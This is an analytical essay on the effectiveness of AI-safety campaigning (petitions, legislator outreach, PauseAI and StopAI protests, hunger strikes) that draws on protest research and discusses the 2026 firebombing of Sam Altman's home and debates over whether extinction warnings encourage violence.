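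Suppose a bill on AI testing would make Denise safer, and that this safety is worth $1,000 to her. If a phone call from her would raise the bill's chance of passing by one in 100,000, the call is worth one cent to her, too little to justify spending ten minutes on it. But if 300 million Americans would gain as much as she would, the same call is worth $3 million to the country. Someone who cares about other people may therefore have a good reason to call, provided she believes her call would make that much difference.

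Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to march, much as Olson predicted. Organisers who publicise a large expected turnout may therefore lead some supporters to think they aren't needed.

Many sympathisers also drop out for more ordinary reasons. The sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema followed residents of a Dutch community before a national demonstration against nuclear missiles in 1983. About three-quarters sympathised with the demonstration, but only 4% went. Some had never heard from the organisers, many had heard but did not want to go, and more than half of those who planned to go stayed at home.

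AI campaigners also struggle because people rarely think about the subject, and many warnings haven't asked for anything an ordinary reader could do. Opponents of data centres have neither problem, because they live near the site, know which council will vote on it and can ask the council to refuse. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion. Most of these opponents were not trying to prevent extinction.

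### Four ways an action can work

A letter or protest can get news coverage, change public opinion, bring a group new members, or change what a government or company does. It may achieve one of these without the others. For example, a stunt can put a group on the front page but make readers dislike the group, and a petition that changes no law can still give its organisers 50,000 email addresses.

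Campaigners and their critics tend to assume that a petition, letter or protest caused whatever happened next. Researchers can estimate its effects more accurately when chance determines who receives a message or where a protest takes place.

### Open letters

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

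The letter did not change what companies did, but it got worldwide coverage and helped start an organised movement. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the letter inspired the name of PauseAI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands two months later, and that the Future of Life Institute is now the group's largest single funder. Trippenbach and colleagues are right that no mass mobilisation followed, although a small one did.

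The letter's influence on governments is harder to judge. Within eight months President Biden had signed his executive order on AI and Britain had held its summit at Bletchley Park. But GPT-4 had come out only eight days before the letter, and politicians were already hearing a lot about ChatGPT, so they might have done the same things without the letter.

The institute's next petition, in October 2025, was much shorter. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Anyone could sign online, and more than 100,000 people did. Early signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The petition did not lead any government to impose such a ban in the following months.

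Signing a petition is so easy that it may satisfy people who would otherwise have done more. Kirk Kristofferson and colleagues found in 2014 that people who showed token support for a charity in public, for example by wearing its pin, were less willing to help it later than people who had shown support privately. They suggested that the public gesture had already satisfied people's wish to look good. If this also holds for AI petitions, organisers should ask signatories to do something harder soon after signing, and put less emphasis on displaying their names.

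In July 2026, employees of AI companies issued their own open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". An employee who signs such a letter risks more than a celebrity does and knows more about the systems. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. His staff may have influenced him, but the Hugging Face break-in, also in July, gave every company a reason to reconsider its pace.

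### Messages and briefings to legislators

Messages from constituents can change votes, at least on some bills. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents call randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. Those legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it than colleagues who got no such calls. The random selection makes this far better evidence of influence than any open letter can offer.

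Legislators also respond to information about what voters think. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators. Those who received the results voted more in line with their constituents' opinions than the others did. Campaigners could likewise send legislators polls on AI from their own districts, which wouldn't require organizing a protest.

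Both experiments took place in state legislatures, on subjects where many members had probably heard little from their voters. Voters would find it harder to influence a bill that AI investors spend millions to defeat, or to influence Congress, whose offices receive far more mail. Congressional staff have told researchers that a message someone wrote herself has more influence than a form letter, so 200 personal letters about AI might achieve more than 2,000 identical ones.

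ControlAI combines constituents' emails with briefings by its own staff, but nobody knows how much the emails have helped it win signatures in Westminster. A member of Parliament who has had 30 emails about superintelligence may be readier to take a meeting, or may be annoyed. ControlAI could test this by inviting people in randomly chosen constituencies to write before it offers their representatives a briefing, then comparing how many representatives accept there and in other constituencies.

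### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and it still uses only legal methods. Its separate American organisation, PauseAI US, makes volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, according to a statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had "kicked out" two activists who wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. The two, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founded StopAI in 2024.

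StopAI concentrated on OpenAI. In November 2025 a member of its legal defence team made national headlines by serving Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Readers of those stories would have learned that somebody had interrupted Altman, but not necessarily why StopAI thinks AI could kill everyone. The next month Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

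He had also gone on hunger strike that September outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Two other men, Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, held hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi's request was much narrower. He wanted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to say publicly that his company would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other leading companies did too.

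Hassabis made no such promise during the strike. But in January 2026, when an interviewer in Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, he said he thought so. The hunger strikers could claim some credit for getting people to discuss that question, though it is also an obvious one to ask someone who has spent years calling for caution.

A narrow complaint seems to have helped PauseAI win over politicians. In June 2025 it protested outside DeepMind because Google had released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the model's safety tests. Two months later PauseAI released a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety commitment. They could sign without believing that AI might cause human extinction, since they could check when the model and the safety details came out. The letter changed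 what some politicians were willing to say in public, but the protest may have contributed little.

### What researchers know about protest

Most research on protest deals with causes other than AI. The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied protests by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972, comparing peaceful ones with those in which protesters started violence. To test whether violence affected voting, he used rain, which keeps people indoors but should not otherwise change how they vote months later. Rainier places had less violence in April 1968, after Martin Luther King was murdered, and Wasow compared how white people there and elsewhere voted that November.

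Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran experiments in which people read about the same movement using either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) gave everyone the same description of a moderate group and varied only whether another group in its movement was radical. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments on climate protests. The table separates the kinds of success these researchers measured.

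| Research | Action | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasow | Peaceful protest | News coverage | More about civil rights |
| Wasow | Peaceful protest | Votes in nearby counties | Democratic share rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points |
| Wasow | Violent protest | News coverage | More about restoring order |
| Wasow | Violent protest | White votes in 1968 | Moved 1.5 to 7.9 points towards Republicans |
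| Feinberg and colleagues | Extreme tactics | Support for the movement | Fell in all six experiments |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Extreme tactics | Support for its cause | Fell in five of the six |
| Simpson and colleagues | Radical tactics by another group | Support for the moderate group | Rose |
| Anthropocene Magazine | Extreme climate protests | Support for the protesters' group | Fell |
| Anthropocene Magazine | Extreme climate protests | Concern about climate change | Rose |

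Extreme protest tactics usually make people like the protesters less, but researchers disagree about how these tactics affect support for the cause. Surveys in Britain suggest that the harm to the cause can be small. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, before, during and after several weeks of disruption by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Support for climate policies did not fall. After Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022, support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

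This may not apply to AI. By 2022 most British people had held an opinion on climate change for years, so an irritating protest was unlikely to alter it. Far fewer have made up their minds about superintelligence, and someone who first hears of it from a protester blocking the road might turn against the cause.

Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics helped the moderate group because it looked reasonable by comparison. This could happen with AI only if the public can tell PauseAI from StopAI, and their similar names make that harder. People who confuse the two may hold PauseAI responsible for blockades that its rules forbid.

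There are no experiments on AI protests in particular. In 2023 *Go Mobilize* noted that nobody had done significant research on whether they work, and looked instead at European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. That campaign changed policy, and from 1998 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for about six years. But mad cow disease had just destroyed many Europeans' trust in food regulators, which made the protesters' task easier. A researcher could start studying AI protests by showing people news reports of a march, a blockade and a hunger strike outside the same company, then asking separately what they think of the protesters, of AI and of a proposed law.

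### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas later that morning at OpenAI's headquarters. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that he had a document that called for killing AI executives and listed names and addresses. He allegedly wrote in it about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, according to *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

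State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges, according to SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). In July his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

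His known links to campaign groups are slight, although most of the information comes from the groups themselves. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he had posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server in about two years and had never held a role or attended an event. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. StopAI said he once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there after hearing that it would. Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

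### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

Some people in the industry and the White House blamed the warnings within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that such ideas "do have consequences", as quoted in NonZero Newsletter. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to be violent.

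In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, StopAI's co-founder, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another StopAI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and StopAI says it had removed him from the group.

Campaigners reply that AI executives have issued much the same warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* observes that Altman and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, and that Altman did so again in the blog post asking everyone to calm down. This is a good answer to Lehane, whose own employer helped to spread the idea, but it does not answer Weiss-Blatt, because a frightening claim could push someone towards violence whoever makes it.

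PauseAI also argues that a peaceful movement prevents violence, since frightened people will look for something to do and a lone person has nobody to restrain him. The accused man's record on the two forums does not fit this claim well. He found both movements, met moderators who enforced their rules and, if the charges are true, attacked Altman anyway. But nobody can count the people whom a march or a phone bank has kept from violence.

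Anti-AI violence can also happen without any belief in extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and the councillor said he found a note reading "No data centers". Princeton University researchers counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres in a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on the firebombing. Warnings of extinction might add to such hostility, as *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) suggests, but they aren't its only source.

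Experiments provide a little evidence that political language can affect support for violence. The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found in 2014 that violent metaphors, such as promises to "fight" for voters, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. However, he measured attitudes rather than behavior. Predictions of disaster are also not violent metaphors, so they may have a different effect or none.

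If prosecutors have described the accused man's document accurately, it suggests that fear of extinction shaped the attack. The psychosis his lawyer describes could explain why he reacted violently when almost nobody else has. Many millions of people have heard the same warnings without hurting anyone, so the risk from any one speech must be tiny. Speakers still have reason to take care, because a single listener could carry out an attack. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks, rejected the blame but said that high stakes can sound like a justification for extreme action and that work to prevent radicalisation must be continuous.

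Speakers can, with little effort, name a lawful remedy and say plainly that violence would be wrong. They can also direct anger at a company's decisions and leave out executives' families and addresses. This last restraint is harder than it sounds, because having a small group of culprits helps keep the public interested in an issue.

Critics sometimes treat demands for an enforced international ban as incitement. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky responds that legal force differs from individual violence. He wants governments to gather the specialised chips that AI needs into a limited number of supervised data centres, and he concedes that this means force. But people can foresee what a law will punish and avoid doing it, whereas a victim of individual violence cannot foresee or avoid the attack. People ordinarily make the same distinction about taxes, which are also enforced,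 and do not accuse a tax's supporters of inciting robbery.

Campaigners also expect violence to damage their cause. *You can't trust violence* predicts that it would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse for crackdowns and make international cooperation harder. Wasow's results support the general point. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that nobody wants to publish a paper showing that violent protest works, so the literature may be biased. That is possible, but people who think violence is immoral can reject it whatever the studies show.

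Weiss-Blatt's charge can also cover people who have nothing to do with extremism. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He recommends taking groups that want regulation or a pause seriously, partly because the 19th-century Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

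### Public campaigns or quiet work with officials

Some people who worry about AI think mass campaigning does harm. They argue that a minister or regulator may be willing to adopt a testing rule when only specialists are watching. Once thousands of people march for it, opponents have to take a position, companies start spending money on the issue, and legislators who give way look as if they have lost. On this view, campaigners would achieve more by advising officials privately.

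There is good evidence that an issue's prominence can divide politicians. The political scientist Frances Lee found that senators voted more along party lines when a president had taken up an issue, even on subjects such as space exploration, where party ideology offers little guidance. In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI was not yet a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. Six months later, the US president was calling the danger a hoax. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going into opposing AI camps had already polarised the field and weakened policymakers' response.

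Private work has also produced results. The donors who spent a decade on elite institutions created a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. These people can draft a rule or explain a test result when an official needs it, which no crowd can do. But when officials act without public attention, their successors can reverse the work just as quietly. Trump revoked Biden's executive order with only a signature, and few voters noticed.

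Secrecy also tends to suit companies. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in several countries and found that business usually got the rules it wanted when the public was not paying attention, because managers had unmatched expertise and access. An AI safety adviser who prefers private meetings will compete with lobbyists who attend many more of them.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a huge budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban was in it. Governors, state attorneys general, child-safety groups and others then campaigned publicly against the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Public attention very probably led to the ban's removal, since the proposal's merits had barely changed in six weeks. Yet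 this attention did not divide the parties, perhaps because opponents talked about children, musicians and the rights of states, and each party had its own reasons to object.

That success also came from stopping something, which is usually easier than passing a law. The usefulness of a public campaign probably depends on the request. A march would do little for someone who wants a regulator to add one test to a technical standard, and it could lose them a sympathetic official. Public pressure matters more for a request to halt the development of superintelligence, because politicians would have to confront some of the richest companies in the world, and few will do that for an adviser who lacks voters' support.
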